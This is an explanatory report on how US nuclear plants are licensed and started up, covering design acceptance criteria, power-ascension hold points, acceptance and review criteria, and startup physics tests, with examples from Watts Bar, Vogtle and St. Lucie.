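The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Interim Report on the Use of Design Acceptance Criteria* (1992) noted that, unlike ordinary ITAAC, design acceptance criteria committed the licensee to a design process. By June the committee thought the criteria for piping and radiation could work with some changes, but it could not yet judge those for the control room or digital systems.

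In January 1994 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was "generally satisfied" with all four sets, but it objected that the staff had no identifiable set of criteria for digital systems. The committee complained in its *Final Report on the Use of the Design Acceptance Criteria Process* (1994) that the staff had relied on a "menagerie" of rules, guides and industry standards. Most of them predated any significant use of digital technology in reactor safety systems, and several were obsolescent or worse. The committee praised the staff's review model for the control room, which had specific acceptance criteria.

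Taylor replied in the NRC's *Final Report on the Use of Design Acceptance Criteria (DAC)* (1994) that the staff had to balance existing criteria against rapidly changing technology. The industry was using the standards in question, and the staff had relied on them when operating plants installed digital equipment. He agreed that the NRC's review plan needed updating. The NRC certified the ABWR on May 12, 1997, according to its *Issued Design Certification*. The general guidance that the committee had wanted on an "expedited basis" came the following month, when the NRC revised the review plan's chapter on instrumentation and control (NRC, 2005).

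No company has built an ABWR or GE's later ESBWR in the United States, so no licensee has had to keep GE's promises for either design. The ESBWR's 2005 design document still had separate sections on piping, software, human factors and radiation protection. NRC reviewers of that design found software entries that required compliance with a set of review criteria, but they could not tell where those criteria were written down.

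The AP1000 provides the only evidence from finished American plants. Westinghouse completed more of the design and applied to amend its certification. The amended version, which the NRC approved in 2011, removed the design acceptance criteria for human factors and revised those for digital controls. Southern had to satisfy the remaining design acceptance criteria at Vogtle along with the rest of the ITAAC. The NRC's findings for the two units show that it accepted the results, but two units that one company built side by side can't settle the argument about standardization.

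From the beginning, the NRC's staff wanted applicants to minimize their use of these criteria because, according to Taylor's paper, unfinished systems might affect each other in unforeseen ways. Jackson's slides from a 2008 meeting on closing ITAAC show how an applicant could provide more information at the start. Even without a finished computer system, it could state the earthquake shaking, temperature and electrical interference that the equipment must withstand, and the minimum speed and precision of its data. Inspectors can measure all of these. An owner also has a commercial reason to prefer a more complete design, since each open criterion postpones design work, and possibly a dispute, until construction is under way.

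### Planning for the software to fail

The NRC relied on more than the development process. Under a policy its commissioners adopted in 1993, an applicant must assume that a shared software fault could occur even in a carefully developed system, and must work through the accidents in its safety analysis with such a fault present. If the fault would disable a safety function, the plant needs a diverse backup, meaning one different enough that the same fault is unlikely to affect it. The backup could be a simpler system built with other technology, and it need not meet every standard for safety equipment if its quality is good enough.

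The policy also requires displays and manual controls in the control room that are independent of the safety computers. The staff had wanted these to be safety-grade. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1992) thought other arrangements might be acceptable, and the commissioners left "safety-grade" out of the final requirement. The certified ABWR included diverse backups for the worst common-mode failures of its safety computers.

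In May 2023, the commissioners changed the policy to let applicants use risk analysis to justify measures other than a diverse backup. Applicants may also propose an alternative to the independent controls if the plant would be comparably safe. These changes could avoid the expense of a second system where a software failure would do little harm. They also give more weight to estimates of risk, which Lewis had told the commissioners in 1992 would be impossible for this kind of software. An applicant can avoid part of that problem by assuming that the software fails and calculating the consequences, which doesn't require knowing how likely the failure is.

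## Where does the climb to full power stop, and who lets it go on?

On its first climb to full power, a new reactor usually stops at three or more levels for tests. The NRC inspects some of the tests and results, but the licensee can usually decide to raise the power again without the NRC's approval.

### Where the hold points are

In Regulatory Guide 1.68, the NRC asks the licensee of a pressurized-water reactor to set hold points at least at about 25, 50 and 75 percent power. The licensee itself designates the people who review the test results and approve moving to higher power.

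For boiling-water reactors, the guide calls for hold points at suitable combinations of power and flow instead of giving percentages, because power alone doesn't describe the state of the core. If water flows through the core more slowly at the same power, more of it turns to steam. Steam slows neutrons less effectively than water does, so the amount of steam affects the power, which in turn affects the amount of steam. At high power and low flow, this feedback can make the power oscillate. Test planners therefore mark their plateaus on a chart of power against flow. GE-Hitachi's *ABWR Design Control Document Tier 2 Chapter 14 Initial Test Program* (2010) includes such a chart for the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, and Grand Gulf Nuclear Generating Station's *Updated Final Safety Analysis Report (UFSAR)* (2016) includes one for that Mississippi plant.

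The guide is not legally binding, so a licensee can use a different method if it gives the NRC enough information to verify that the plant complies with the regulations. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, used some of this freedom at Unit 2 of its Watts Bar plant. *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant, Unit 2, Transmittal of Initial Startup Report* (2016) lists plateaus at 30, 50, 75, 90 and 100 percent. TVA worked from the guide's second revision, published in 1978.

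Other documents do bind the licensee. NRC regulations require a test program with written procedures and acceptance limits, and an applicant must describe its testing plans in its safety report. The license can add conditions. Vogtle Unit 3's license required Southern Nuclear to complete the power ascension tests and then notify the NRC in writing, which it did in *Combined License (COL) License Condition 2.D.(5)(d) Completion of Power Ascension Tests* (2023). Southern therefore couldn't simply drop a test, but it could decide for itself whether the results at 25 percent power were good enough to go to 50 percent.

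### What the tests are, and their order

The table shows the main tests at Watts Bar Unit 2, a pressurized-water reactor.

| Level | Main tests | What engineers want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15 percent, turbine not connected to the grid | Steam dump controls; feedwater control through the small bypass valves | Can the plant get rid of its heat without the turbine? |
| 30 percent | Map of power across the core; transfer of feedwater control to the main valves; calibration of flow instruments | Is the core producing heat where the designers predicted, and do the instruments agree? |
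| 50 percent | Turbine trip combined with a loss of outside electricity; automatic reactor control | Does the plant settle down after losing its turbine and the grid together? |
| 75 percent | Small load swings; reactor coolant flow; pipe vibration | Do the controls follow changes in demand? |
| 90 percent | Calibration of temperature and flow instruments | Will the readings be right at full power? |
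| 100 percent | Large load reduction; trip from full power; shutdown from outside the control room | Can the plant ride out the largest disturbances it is likely to meet? |

TVA repeated some checks, such as those for pipe vibration and loose parts, at most power levels because the results can change with power. It also moved some tests to different levels. Problems with the turbine controls prevented the first load swings at 50 percent, so TVA did them at 45 percent on the way to 75 percent. It did the shutdown from outside the control room at about 30 percent, although that test belonged to the 100 percent sequence.

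The order follows the rule that plant safety should never depend entirely on untested equipment. For example, when the turbine suddenly stops taking steam, twelve steam dump valves send it straight to the condenser. TVA first opened and closed these valves in January 2016, with no steam flowing and months before the reactor went critical. One valve opened but didn't close because someone had left a small needle valve in its air system shut. TVA corrected this and checked the other eleven. It then tested the valves with steam at low power before trying the large load reduction from full power, which relies on them.

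TVA treated the trip system the same way. In January it tested the breakers that cut power to the control rod drives. In May, before the reactor first went critical, it brought the plant to operating temperature and timed the fall of all 57 control rods.

*Specific Information to be Included in Final Safety Analysis Reports*, a chapter of the ABWR's design document, requires a licensee to ask the NRC's permission if it wants to load fuel before finishing every preoperational test. The request must list the tests, justify the delay for each unfinished part and give a date for completing it.

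### The check before raising power

The NRC's *Power Level Plateau Data Review* (Inspection Procedure 72600, 1980) describes what inspectors check before a pressurized-water reactor leaves the 25 percent power plateau. In five steps, they review the licensee's evaluation of the results and its authorization to continue.

1. The licensee has completed all the tests. If it left out a required test, it must have documented authorization from the NRC's reactor licensing office.
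2. It has evaluated and resolved every anomaly.
3. It has reviewed the operating limits that apply at the next level and put them fully into force.
4. It has surveyed the core and the plant to make sure that the increase, and operation at the new level, will be safe. The surveys should cover the distribution of neutrons in the core, the core's performance, the heat balance and any leaks from the reactor coolant system.
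5. It has extrapolated the results so far, compared them with predictions, and judged it "reasonable and prudent" to continue to at least the next plateau.

The third step deals with protections that must change as power rises. Before power rose to 30 percent at Watts Bar, for example, the staff adjusted the neutron level at which the reactor would trip automatically.

The fifth step is to project the results to higher power. Suppose the hottest part of the fuel produces 3 kilowatts per foot of rod at 25 percent power. If heat output rises in proportion to power, it will produce 6 at 50 percent. Engineers compare that figure with the design prediction and the operating limit. A result well within the limit at 25 percent can still indicate a problem at 75, and this step is meant to catch it while the power is low.

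An inspector can check the first four steps largely from records. "Reasonable and prudent" has no numerical threshold, so an inspector would find it hard to prove that a licensee had misjudged it. It does give the licensee a reason to stop when every test has passed but the results look odd as a whole. The NRC's *AP1000 Startup Test Inspections* (2019), a newer procedure for reactors like Vogtle's, warns that results can each be within expectations and still "collectively indicate unexpected results".

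### Who gives the approval

At Watts Bar, the plant manager approved each move to the next plateau. A review group advised him. Its members came from plant operations, reactor engineering, site engineering, the corporate fuel department, the testing team and Westinghouse, which designed the reactor. After each set of tests, the group checked that the staff had done all the required tests, dealt with any deficiencies and repeated tests where necessary, and that the results met the acceptance criteria.

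The manager of the test program chaired the group and also drew up the program's schedule. As at South Texas, the person leading the review knew the tests well but also had a reason to want the program finished. The ABWR document likewise gives the decision at each hold point to plant management and a coordinating group that includes the owner and the reactor supplier.

The NRC's part is smaller. For an AP1000, inspectors must choose at least four startup tests, review the procedures, watch the tests and do their own technical analysis of the results. The agency expects this to take about 80 hours per test. Licensees do not have to delay a test until the inspector arrives, and inspectors are not supposed to ask them to. When Southern reported that it had finished the low-power tests at Vogtle Unit 3, the agency acknowledged the notice by email (*RECEIPT Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Unit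 3 Combined License (COL) License Condition*, 2023).

The NRC can still order a plant to stop, and it sometimes writes hold points of its own into a license. A low-power license limits a reactor to about 5 percent of full power, and some approvals for older reactors to raise their power have included holds to check the steam dryer.

### Two grades of criteria

Startup programs have two grades of acceptance criteria because a new plant will miss some of its predictions. Licensees shouldn't have to stop the climb to full power for trivial misses, but the criteria would be useless if no miss stopped it.

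At General Electric's boiling-water reactors, Level 1 criteria come from values the designers assigned to the plant or its equipment, often because the safety analysis relies on them. If a test result doesn't meet one of these criteria, the operators must put the plant in a hold condition that earlier testing has shown to be safe. They may continue with tests compatible with that condition. The staff must resolve the problem, by adjusting equipment or by engineering analysis, and then repeat the relevant part of the test to show that the result meets the criterion.

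Level 2 criteria are based on how well a system is expected to perform. Failing to meet one does not necessarily change the test program, but the staff investigate the equipment settings, the measurements and the calculations behind the prediction, since any of these could be wrong.

The test of a pressure controller shows the difference. Pressure matters in a boiling-water reactor because a rise collapses some of the steam bubbles in the core, which increases the power. The controller keeps the pressure steady by moving the valves that admit steam to the turbine. To test it, engineers change the pressure setting by a few pounds per square inch (psi) and record how the pressure settles. It may swing above and below the new setting several times. If $A_n$ is the height of one peak above the new setting and $A_{n+1}$ is the height of the next, the decay ratio is

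$$r = \frac{A_{n+1}}{A_n}.$$

A typical Level 1 criterion is that the swings must not grow, so $r$ must not exceed 1. A typical Level 2 criterion is that $r$ should be no more than 0.25.

Suppose the first peak is 4 psi above the setting and the second is 0.8 psi above it. The decay ratio is 0.2, so the controller passes both criteria and the program continues.

If the second peak is 2 psi, the ratio is 0.5, which misses the Level 2 criterion. The swings still die away, but they take six cycles to shrink to less than 2 percent of their original size, compared with three at a ratio of 0.25. Engineers would look for the cause and probably adjust the controller, but operators could go on to other tests in the meantime.

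If the second peak is 5 psi, the swings are growing, which is a Level 1 miss. The operators would end the test and return the plant to a stable condition, perhaps at lower power or on a backup controller. They could still survey radiation levels or calibrate instruments, but they could not trip the turbine, because the plant's response would depend on the controller that had just failed. After the repair, they would have to repeat the pressure test.

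TVA also used two grades of criteria at Watts Bar, but its rules were looser. It treated a missed "acceptance criterion" as a safety-related issue, for which testing "may be stopped". A missed "review criterion" was a sign of a possible error in measurement or design, and did not require testing to stop. Staff had to write up both kinds of miss in a condition report, the plant's internal record of a problem.

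### Vogtle Unit 3 in 2023

Vogtle Unit 3 first went critical in March 2023 and began supplying electricity to the grid in April. It reached full power by the end of May, and its owners expected commercial operation in June, according to World Nuclear News' *Vogtle 3 reaches full power* (2023). *Vogtle Unit 3 reaches 100 percent energy output*, an announcement by Georgia Power, the plant's largest owner, describes site engineers gathering and evaluating data at each power level.

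The NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant (VEGP), Unit 3* (2023) covers inspections from April through June, when Southern tested the plant at 25, 50 and 75 percent power. The tests at 25 and 50 percent included the plant's response to a loss of outside electricity. Inspectors watched the crew trip the reactor from a workstation outside the control room, to see whether the crew could keep it stable for at least 30 minutes. They also watched a trip from full power. The inspectors reported no findings.

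Commercial operation slipped to July 31. In June, Georgia Power found a degraded seal in the main generator's hydrogen system, and the unit was in an outage at the end of the month. An earlier delay came before the reactor went critical, when workers found a cooling system pipe vibrating too much. Southern told the NRC on July 28 that it had successfully completed the power ascension tests.

This record contains little about how often Vogtle missed its criteria. The inspectors list seven condition reports among the documents they reviewed for a test of the system that quickly cuts reactor power after a loss of load, but they do not describe the reports. TVA published much more about Watts Bar.

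### Watts Bar Unit 2 in 2016

Watts Bar Unit 2 received its operating license in October 2015 and went critical on May 23, 2016. It then took 136 days to finish its tests.

| Plateau | Date completed (2016) |
|---|---|
| 30 percent | June 16 |
| 50 percent | July 16 |
| 75 percent | July 29 |
| 90 percent | August 29 |
| 100 percent | October 6 |

Most of the trouble was in the turbine, the generator and the steam and feedwater systems. On May 27, operators heard an unexpected noise as they brought the turbine up to speed, and shut down the reactor so workers could repair the turbine. On June 5, a valve that controls steam to the turbine failed open 47 minutes after the unit connected to the grid. Steam pressure fell, the reactor tripped, and the emergency cooling system injected water. Several steam leaks forced the crew to trip the turbine. In the second half of June, the unit lost a feedwater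 pump while rising to 50 percent power, and the reactor tripped again. Overheating parts in the generator's electrical connections led to two outages in August. On August 23, another feedwater pump slowed, and the operators manually tripped the reactor.

The unit first got above 98 percent power on August 30. At 9:09 that evening, a fault in one of the main transformers started a fire, and the turbine and reactor tripped automatically. TVA replaced the transformer with a spare and reconnected the unit to the grid on September 26. Larson writes in *Watts Bar Unit 2 Nuclear Plant Completes Power Ascension Testing* that the last test, a 50 percent load reduction from full power, took place on September 30. Commercial operation followed on October 19. The startup came more than three months later than TVA had budgeted, according to the Times Free Press' *Watts Bar power ascension tests completed*.

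The reviews at the hold points caused very little of this delay. At both 30 and 50 percent, the review group approved the results on the day the last test or survey ended. Its members had presumably followed the results as they came in, but we can't tell from the speed of approval how carefully they reviewed them.

TVA still had to test a trip from full power, and it used the one the fire had caused on August 30. Engineers compared the data from that trip with what the planned test would have measured and judged the two equivalent. The plant had met all the acceptance criteria but missed one review criterion, because the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls reactor coolant pressure, did not return to its target within 30 minutes. Westinghouse judged the response acceptable. Using this trip seems sensible, since another would have put more stress on the plant and provided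 much the same information.

### How often Watts Bar missed its criteria

TVA's chronology records missed review criteria at every plateau. From 30 percent upward, eleven test runs missed at least one, five of them in the 100 percent sequence. Most of the misses were small. In the first load swing test, for example, steam pressure dipped 28.5 psi below its final value, when the criterion allowed 25. TVA usually dealt with such a miss by recalibrating an instrument or having its own engineers or Westinghouse confirm that the result was acceptable.

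Misses of acceptance criteria were less common. At least four tests missed a criterion at 30 percent power or above, and more did before the reactor went critical. Some misses led to repairs and others didn't. When pipes near a feedwater pump vibrated too much in May, workers adjusted a loose hanger and the repeat test passed. But a temperature reading in one of the four coolant loops missed its criterion at full power in August and again in September. TVA concluded that this raised no safety concern and did not violate the licensing basis, and it finished the program with the criterion unmet. Read strictly, the Level 1 rule would have required a passing repeat test.

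TVA also changed some criteria after missing them. The control rod position indicators were supposed to agree with the demanded position to within 12 steps, out of a full travel of about 231, but some did not. The new criterion required only that each indicator show movement "consistent with" the demand. TVA said that the indicators drift as their coils change temperature, and that Unit 1 had behaved the same way. That may well be right, but an inspector can check a 12-step limit much more easily than whether movement is "consistent".

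The steam dump controls raised a more serious question. In one of their three modes, used for a sudden loss of load, the controller's response oscillated with growing swings, which the criteria for the other two modes prohibited. Westinghouse concluded that the controller was responding properly, given its input signals and very sensitive settings. TVA then deleted two of the criteria for the loss-of-load mode and rewrote another to require that the controller respond "properly" to its inputs. The review group approved the change to the test procedure, and TVA revised the safety report to match.

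Southern needed NRC approval to relax the building-gap criterion at Vogtle, and it could show that the plant still met a more basic requirement. In the present case, the company that designed the controls supplied most of the argument for relaxing the criterion, and the new wording left the judgment to engineers. NRC inspectors closed their startup inspection program for the unit with no findings on the testing.

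The best evidence that Westinghouse was right came four months later, in the September 30 load reduction. The plant had to use the steam dump system for a real loss of load from full power, and it met all the acceptance criteria. Water levels in the steam generators swung further than a review criterion allowed, but Westinghouse again judged this acceptable.

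## How are measured results compared with predictions?

Before each measurement in a new core, engineers write down the value they predict, how far the result may differ from it, and what the staff must do if it differs by more. These measurements, called startup physics tests, begin while the crew is loading fuel and continue up to full power. Plants repeat a shorter set after every refueling because each load of fuel makes a slightly different core.

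### Counting neutrons on the way to criticality

A crew withdrawing control rods needs to know how close the reactor is to critical before it gets there. Let $k$ be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, so that the reactor is critical at $k = 1$. Below that, every chain reaction dies out, but a neutron source in the core keeps starting new ones. Each source neutron leads on average to $k$ neutrons in the next generation, $k^2$ in the one after, and so on. The total is the subcritical multiplication:

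$$M = 1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

$M$ is 10 at $k = 0.9$ and 100 at $k = 0.99$. It is awkward to extrapolate because it grows without limit as the reactor approaches criticality, so engineers plot $1/M$, which equals $1-k$ and falls to zero at criticality. They don't need the absolute value of $M$, because dividing the first count rate by each later one gives a curve that reaches zero at the same point.

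Suppose a detector counts 100 neutrons per second at the start, and the crew then withdraws the rods in equal steps.

| Steps taken | Counts per second | $1/M$, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 133 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.50 |

A straight line through these points reaches zero at the fourth step. If the line holds, the detector will count 400 after the third.

The crew still shouldn't take the third and fourth steps together, because equal rod movements don't have equal effects. A rod usually absorbs more neutrons per inch near the middle of its travel than at the ends. Suppose the count after the third step is 800. Then that step has lowered $1/M$ by 0.375, to 0.125, so criticality is only a third of a step away. A full fourth step would take the reactor well past it. If the crew stops to measure after the third step, it learns this while the reactor is still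 subcritical. Crews therefore limit each step based on the latest extrapolation, often to about half the predicted distance to criticality. They must also wait for the count to settle, which takes longer as $k$ approaches 1. A reading taken too soon is too low and makes criticality look further away than it is.

The rules for loading fuel at STPEGS used the same method. The crew began with eight fuel assemblies, for which engineers had calculated a $k$ of no more than 0.90. It then added one assembly at a time and evaluated the count before adding the next. It had to stop immediately if a single assembly unexpectedly doubled the count on all the responding detectors, or multiplied it by five on any one of them. It also had to stop if the concentration of boron, a neutron absorber dissolved in the water, fell by more than 20 parts per million (ppm) between two samples. Loading could not resume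 until someone had explained the drop.

In a pressurized-water reactor, operators commonly withdraw most of the rods first and then dilute the boron until the reactor goes critical. Florida Power & Light's *Extended Power Uprate Cycle 24 Startup Report* (2013) describes one such startup, at St. Lucie Unit 1 in March 2012. The operators started at 1,735 ppm of boron and added water at 132 gallons a minute, then at 88, then at 44. Engineers had predicted that the reactor would go critical at 1,517 ppm, and it did so at 1,512.

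A $1/M$ plot can mislead a crew whose detectors respond to only part of the core. *Startup Physics Testing of Advanced Reactors* (Bays, Jaradat and colleagues, 2024) surveyed past startups of unconventional reactors and found that every program used the $1/M$ method. At Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled reactor in Colorado, one plot made during rod withdrawal curved downward, so the extrapolations put criticality further away than it was. The detectors sat at the sides of the reactor and responded mainly to neutrons from the outer core. When the inner and outer rods were at different depths, the signal no longer followed the average for the whole core, so the operators restricted how they moved the rods.

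### Four predictions about the core

Once the reactor is critical at almost no power, engineers can test their model of the core more precisely. They use reactivity, $(k-1)/k$, expressed in hundred-thousandths, or pcm.

The critical boron concentration is the amount of boron that keeps the reactor critical with the control rods in a stated position, usually fully withdrawn. It is a check on the total amount of fuel and absorber in the core. Control rod worth is the reactivity that a group of rods removes when it moves from fully withdrawn to fully inserted. Rods worth 5,000 pcm would take $k$ from 1 to about 0.952. Rod worth matters because the rods must be able to shut the reactor down.

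The temperature coefficient is the change in reactivity for each degree of warming. If it is negative, warming reduces the power, which helps keep the reactor stable. For the low-power test, engineers measure the isothermal coefficient, with the fuel and water at the same temperature. The power distribution is the share of the heat each fuel assembly produces. Engineers map it with detectors inside the core and compare the map with a calculated one. A mismatch can reveal an assembly in the wrong place.

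These were the comparisons at St. Lucie in 2012:

| Quantity | Predicted | Measured | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical boron concentration, rods withdrawn | 1,517 ppm | 1,517.6 ppm | ±50 ppm |
| Isothermal temperature coefficient | 1.37 pcm/°F | 1.48 pcm/°F | ±2.0 pcm/°F |
| Worth of all rod groups together | 4,994 pcm | 5,486 pcm | ±10 percent |
| Worth of each of seven test groups | 445 to 736 pcm | 477 to 823 pcm | ±15 percent or 100 pcm, whichever is greater |
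| Power distribution | A map of 217 assemblies | Within tolerance at 89, 95 and 100 percent power | Root-mean-square deviation of at most 5 percent |

The root mean square is an average that gives extra weight to large deviations. A further limit of 10 percent applied to the deviation of any assembly producing at least 0.9 times the average power.

A tolerance is useful only if a real fault would produce a result outside it. ISO's *Reload startup physics tests for pressurized water reactors* (2022), an international standard for tests after refueling, therefore calls for measurements and predictions accurate enough to reveal a discrepancy in the core. The boron test performs well by this criterion. The measured value was within about 1 ppm of the prediction in 2012, and Florida Power & Light's *St. Lucie Unit 1, Cycle 21 Startup Physics Testing Report* (2007) shows the same agreement for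 2007. In the 2007 startup, the power maps deviated from predictions by 2.5 percent at 30 percent power and by 1.8 percent at 45 percent power.

The temperature coefficient is a weaker test of the model. In 2012, any value from −0.63 to +3.37 pcm/°F would have passed, so the coefficient could have had either sign and still met the criterion. A separate license limit guarded against a dangerous value by capping the coefficient for the water at +7 pcm/°F until the reactor reached 70 percent power. Engineers derived a value of 3.05 pcm/°F for that coefficient from the test.

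### What a miss obliges the staff to do

The two limits on the temperature coefficient have different purposes. In the terms TVA and ISO use, the tolerance around the prediction is a review criterion, and the license limit is an acceptance criterion, which is tied to safety. A result can meet either criterion and fail the other. Plants use these terms differently, and Florida Power & Light called both kinds acceptance criteria.

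In an invented example, engineers predict a critical boron concentration of 1,300 ppm and the staff measure 1,335. The plant has a review criterion of 50 ppm and an acceptance criterion of 100 ppm, as some plants do. The result passes both, but the core needs more absorber than expected, so it is more reactive than modeled. If each ppm of boron is worth 8 pcm, the error is $35 \times 8 = 280$ pcm. At 1,335 ppm the model would give a $k$ of about 0.997, while the real reactor is critical.

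The fuel might contain slightly more uranium-235 than the engineers assumed, or the solid absorbers in the core might be weaker. The nuclear data or the chemical analysis of the water could also contain an error. The boron result fits all of these explanations, but the other tests may help tell them apart. For example, a misplaced assembly would distort the power map, while a small error in the enrichment of all the fuel might barely affect it.

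If the measurement were 1,360 ppm, it would miss the review criterion. ISO says the staff should then check the measurement process and test conditions, confirm the result by reanalysis or another measurement, and tell the core's designer, which would look for safety consequences. A result of 1,410 ppm would also miss the acceptance criterion, and the staff could no longer rely on the safety analysis without further work.

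The 2022 standard requires plants to resolve any missed criterion, even a review criterion, before raising power to the next plateau. That is stricter than the Level 2 rule at General Electric's reactors, under which testing could often continue during the investigation. But ISO also calls its criteria "flexible" and tells engineers to apply them with common sense and knowledge of similar cores. This leaves room to explain away an inconvenient result, but it also gives engineers a reason to look harder at results that have all passed.

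In the St. Lucie rod measurements, the reference group and all seven test groups were worth more than predicted, by between 7 and 12 percent. The total was 9.8 percent above the design value, just inside the 10 percent tolerance. Florida Power & Light's table lists 9.0 percent because it divides the difference by the measured worth instead of the design worth. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, all eight would be in the same direction only about once in 128 startups.

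The rod group measurements were not independent. The staff measured one reference group by changing the boron concentration, then measured the others by exchanging them with the reference group, so an error in the first measurement would have affected every result. The model could also have underestimated the strength of all the rods. That would be the safer error, because stronger rods make the reactor easier to shut down. But a difference in the same direction across all the groups suggests a common cause, which engineers would miss if they only checked each group against its own tolerance. ISO calls for reviewing related results together for this reason.

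### The power map at St. Lucie in 1976

The same reactor showed a much more serious mismatch with predictions during its first climb to full power. On July 6, 1976, tests showed that the power distribution was not as predicted for 80 percent power. The operators cut power to 50 percent that day for further tests and shut the reactor down on July 10. Florida Power & Light said in its July 23 report to the NRC, *Power Distribution Anomalies* (1976), that it had not yet determined the cause.

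The plant's heat output stayed well below its limit. According to the NRC's inspection report, the highest reading was about 9.8 kilowatts per foot of fuel rod, and the limit was 12.7. Power had become uneven around the core, by nearly 5 percent at its peak, but the company said it had suspended the limit on that imbalance during the physics tests, as its license allowed. The heat limit alone would not have stopped the plant. The staff knew something was wrong because they could compare the measured map with a predicted one.

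Workers then removed fuel assemblies from the core to inspect them. By August 13 they had examined 17, of which eight contained burnable poison rods. These rods hold boron, which absorbs neutrons while the fuel is fresh and is gradually used up. Four of the eight assemblies had a blistered poison rod, though the fuel rods looked normal. Later examination confirmed that poison rods throughout the core had perforated. Some boron had escaped and some had moved within the rods, which changed where the core produced its heat. The company replaced the rods with others of nearly the same design, modified to make the failure less likely. In an update to its report that December, the company recorded that the plant had generated no electricity since July.

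The early physics tests did not detect the problem. In *Repair Report CEN-38(f)-P, Rev. 1 Supplemental Information* (1976), Florida Power & Light told the NRC that rod worths measured at the start of the core's life were in excellent agreement with predictions. The poison rods had probably not yet lost enough boron to affect the measurements. The low-power tests could confirm the core's condition on the day of measurement, but not that it would stay the same after weeks of heat and radiation.

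The company's plan for restarting the reactor took this into account. It would measure the control rods again, and if six groups failed to match their predictions, it would measure two more. If the total was then off by more than 10 percent, it would review the design calculations. The company also planned extra checks at power while the repaired core was new, if it was relying on detectors outside the core. It would compare power maps with predictions every week and measure any growth in the peak along the length of the fuel. It would assume twice the observed growth rate when scheduling the next measurement.

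### Why the prediction has to come first

An engineer who already knows the measured value can usually adjust some uncertain input to the model until its prediction matches the measurement. The adjustment may be correct, but the match is then much weaker evidence for the model.

Japan's High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor, a 30 MW gas-cooled reactor, first went critical in November 1998. Engineers had used two different kinds of calculation to predict how many columns of fuel it would need. Both gave 16, plus or minus one, but the reactor needed 19. As Bays and colleagues explain, the models had not correctly represented nitrogen and boron impurities in the graphite, among other things. The agreement between the two calculations was weak evidence that they were right, probably because they shared some of the same wrong assumptions.

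This mistake did little harm, because the crew was adding fuel in steps and making a new $1/M$ plot after each one. If the reactor had needed less fuel than expected, the same procedure should have given a warning. Engineers later improved the model and calculated 18 columns, plus or minus one. They already knew the correct number by then, and it was just within that range.

At Superphénix, a large sodium-cooled reactor in France, the control rods were significantly weaker than their designers had intended. This was more dangerous than an error in the other direction, because rods that are too weak may not shut the reactor down with enough margin. Engineers corrected the nuclear data in their model, in effect calibrating it to the measurements. The corrected model could make better predictions for later cores, but testing those predictions would require further measurements.

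### How far agreement extends

When measurement and prediction agree, engineers have good reason to trust the model under the conditions they tested, but the agreement may not hold under others. At the Japanese reactor, the measured temperature coefficient agreed with calculations when the coolant averaged more than 400 °C, but not below that. The power coefficient, the change in reactivity as power rises, agreed well with one model below 10 MW but not above. Engineers who stopped testing at 10 MW would have had too much confidence in that model at 30 MW.

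Under ISO's 2018 edition, engineers were to project their results to the next level, as in the NRC's check before a power increase. The Japanese engineers did this at 20 MW and found that the plate supporting the core would exceed its design limit of 470 °C at full power. They investigated the cause, reassessed the plate and raised the limit to 530 °C. The miss led to a new criterion, as at Vogtle and Watts Bar, but the Japanese engineers learned of the problem before the plate reached the old limit.

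Predictions about accidents must extrapolate further from the measurements, because startup tests don't melt fuel. Rod worths and temperature coefficients are inputs to the accident analysis, so confirming them makes its conclusions more credible. But these measurements don't test other parts of the analysis, such as how damaged fuel behaves at temperatures the tests never reach.

Engineers also rely on experience with earlier cores. The American Nuclear Society's standard for tests after refueling requires them to judge results against "previously established test criteria". ISO, which based its own standard on this one, assumes that the plant uses calculation methods that have worked before and that the new core will behave within the range of past experience. If a plant introduces a new fuel design or significantly changes the enrichment, ISO says the plant should consider whether it needs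 more tests.

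## When may a test be skipped because another reactor passed it?

A licensee may skip a test that another reactor has passed if it can persuade the NRC that no difference between the two reactors would change the result. To do that, the licensee has to know what the result depends on. Some tests check a design, for example, whether cooling water circulates without pumps. Others check whether workers built a particular plant correctly, and a result from another plant is poor evidence of that.

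In a large pressurized-water reactor, xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, can make power swing slowly from one part of the core to another. A licensee normally has to show that operators can control these swings, but the NRC's guide on startup testing lets it use results from other plants of "essentially identical design".

### New features and prototype plants

Regulatory Guide 1.68 defines first-of-a-kind tests as new, unique or special tests for new design features, such as a large valve opened by an explosive charge. Applicants should identify these tests early so that the final test program allows for them.

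The guide defines a prototype plant as a reactor that its owner uses to test design features while also running it commercially. It has the same size and all the same features as the standard plant, but it may have extra safety equipment to protect the public and staff during the tests.

10 CFR 50.43(e) applies to designs that differ significantly from earlier water-cooled reactors or depend on passive or other innovative safety features. An applicant can satisfy the rule either by building a prototype or by demonstrating each safety feature through analysis, testing, experience or a combination of these. The second option also requires the applicant to show that the features work acceptably together and to have enough data to check its computer models. Either way, the evidence must cover normal operation, disturbances, specified accidents and an equilibrium core, which has gone through enough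 refuelings that its mix of fresh and used fuel barely changes from one cycle to the next.

### The nine tests Vogtle did not repeat

Westinghouse designated seven AP1000 tests for the first plant only and two for the first three plants. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* gives the reasons and requires the owner of any later plant to either run each test or justify applying the earlier results.

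| Test | Required on | Purpose | NRC approval to skip it at Vogtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating of the large water tank inside containment | First plant | Check how the water mixes as it absorbs the reactor's heat | January 2019 |
| Vibration of the reactor's internal parts | First plant | Check predicted vibration against measurements | January 2019 |
| Hot circulation through the core makeup tanks | First three | Check that emergency water circulates and then drains into the reactor | January 2019 |
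| Rapid depressurization | First three | Check the valves and the forces the escaping steam causes | October 2019 |
| Natural circulation through the passive heat exchanger | First plant | Collect data for the operators' training simulator | December 2019 |
| Natural circulation through the steam generators | First plant | Same | December 2019 |
| Control rods out of position | First plant | Check calculation methods and instrument responses | December 2019 |
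| Following changes in electrical demand | First plant | Show that special control rods can do this without changes in boron | December 2019 |
| Temperature layers in the pressurizer's connecting pipe | First plant | Measure temperatures and the pipe's movement | January 2020 |

Repeating some of these tests would also wear major components, because the makeup tank and depressurization tests subject them to sharp temperature changes. According to the OECD NEA, an intergovernmental nuclear agency, the first three AP1000s needed an extra heating and cooling cycle for the special tests.

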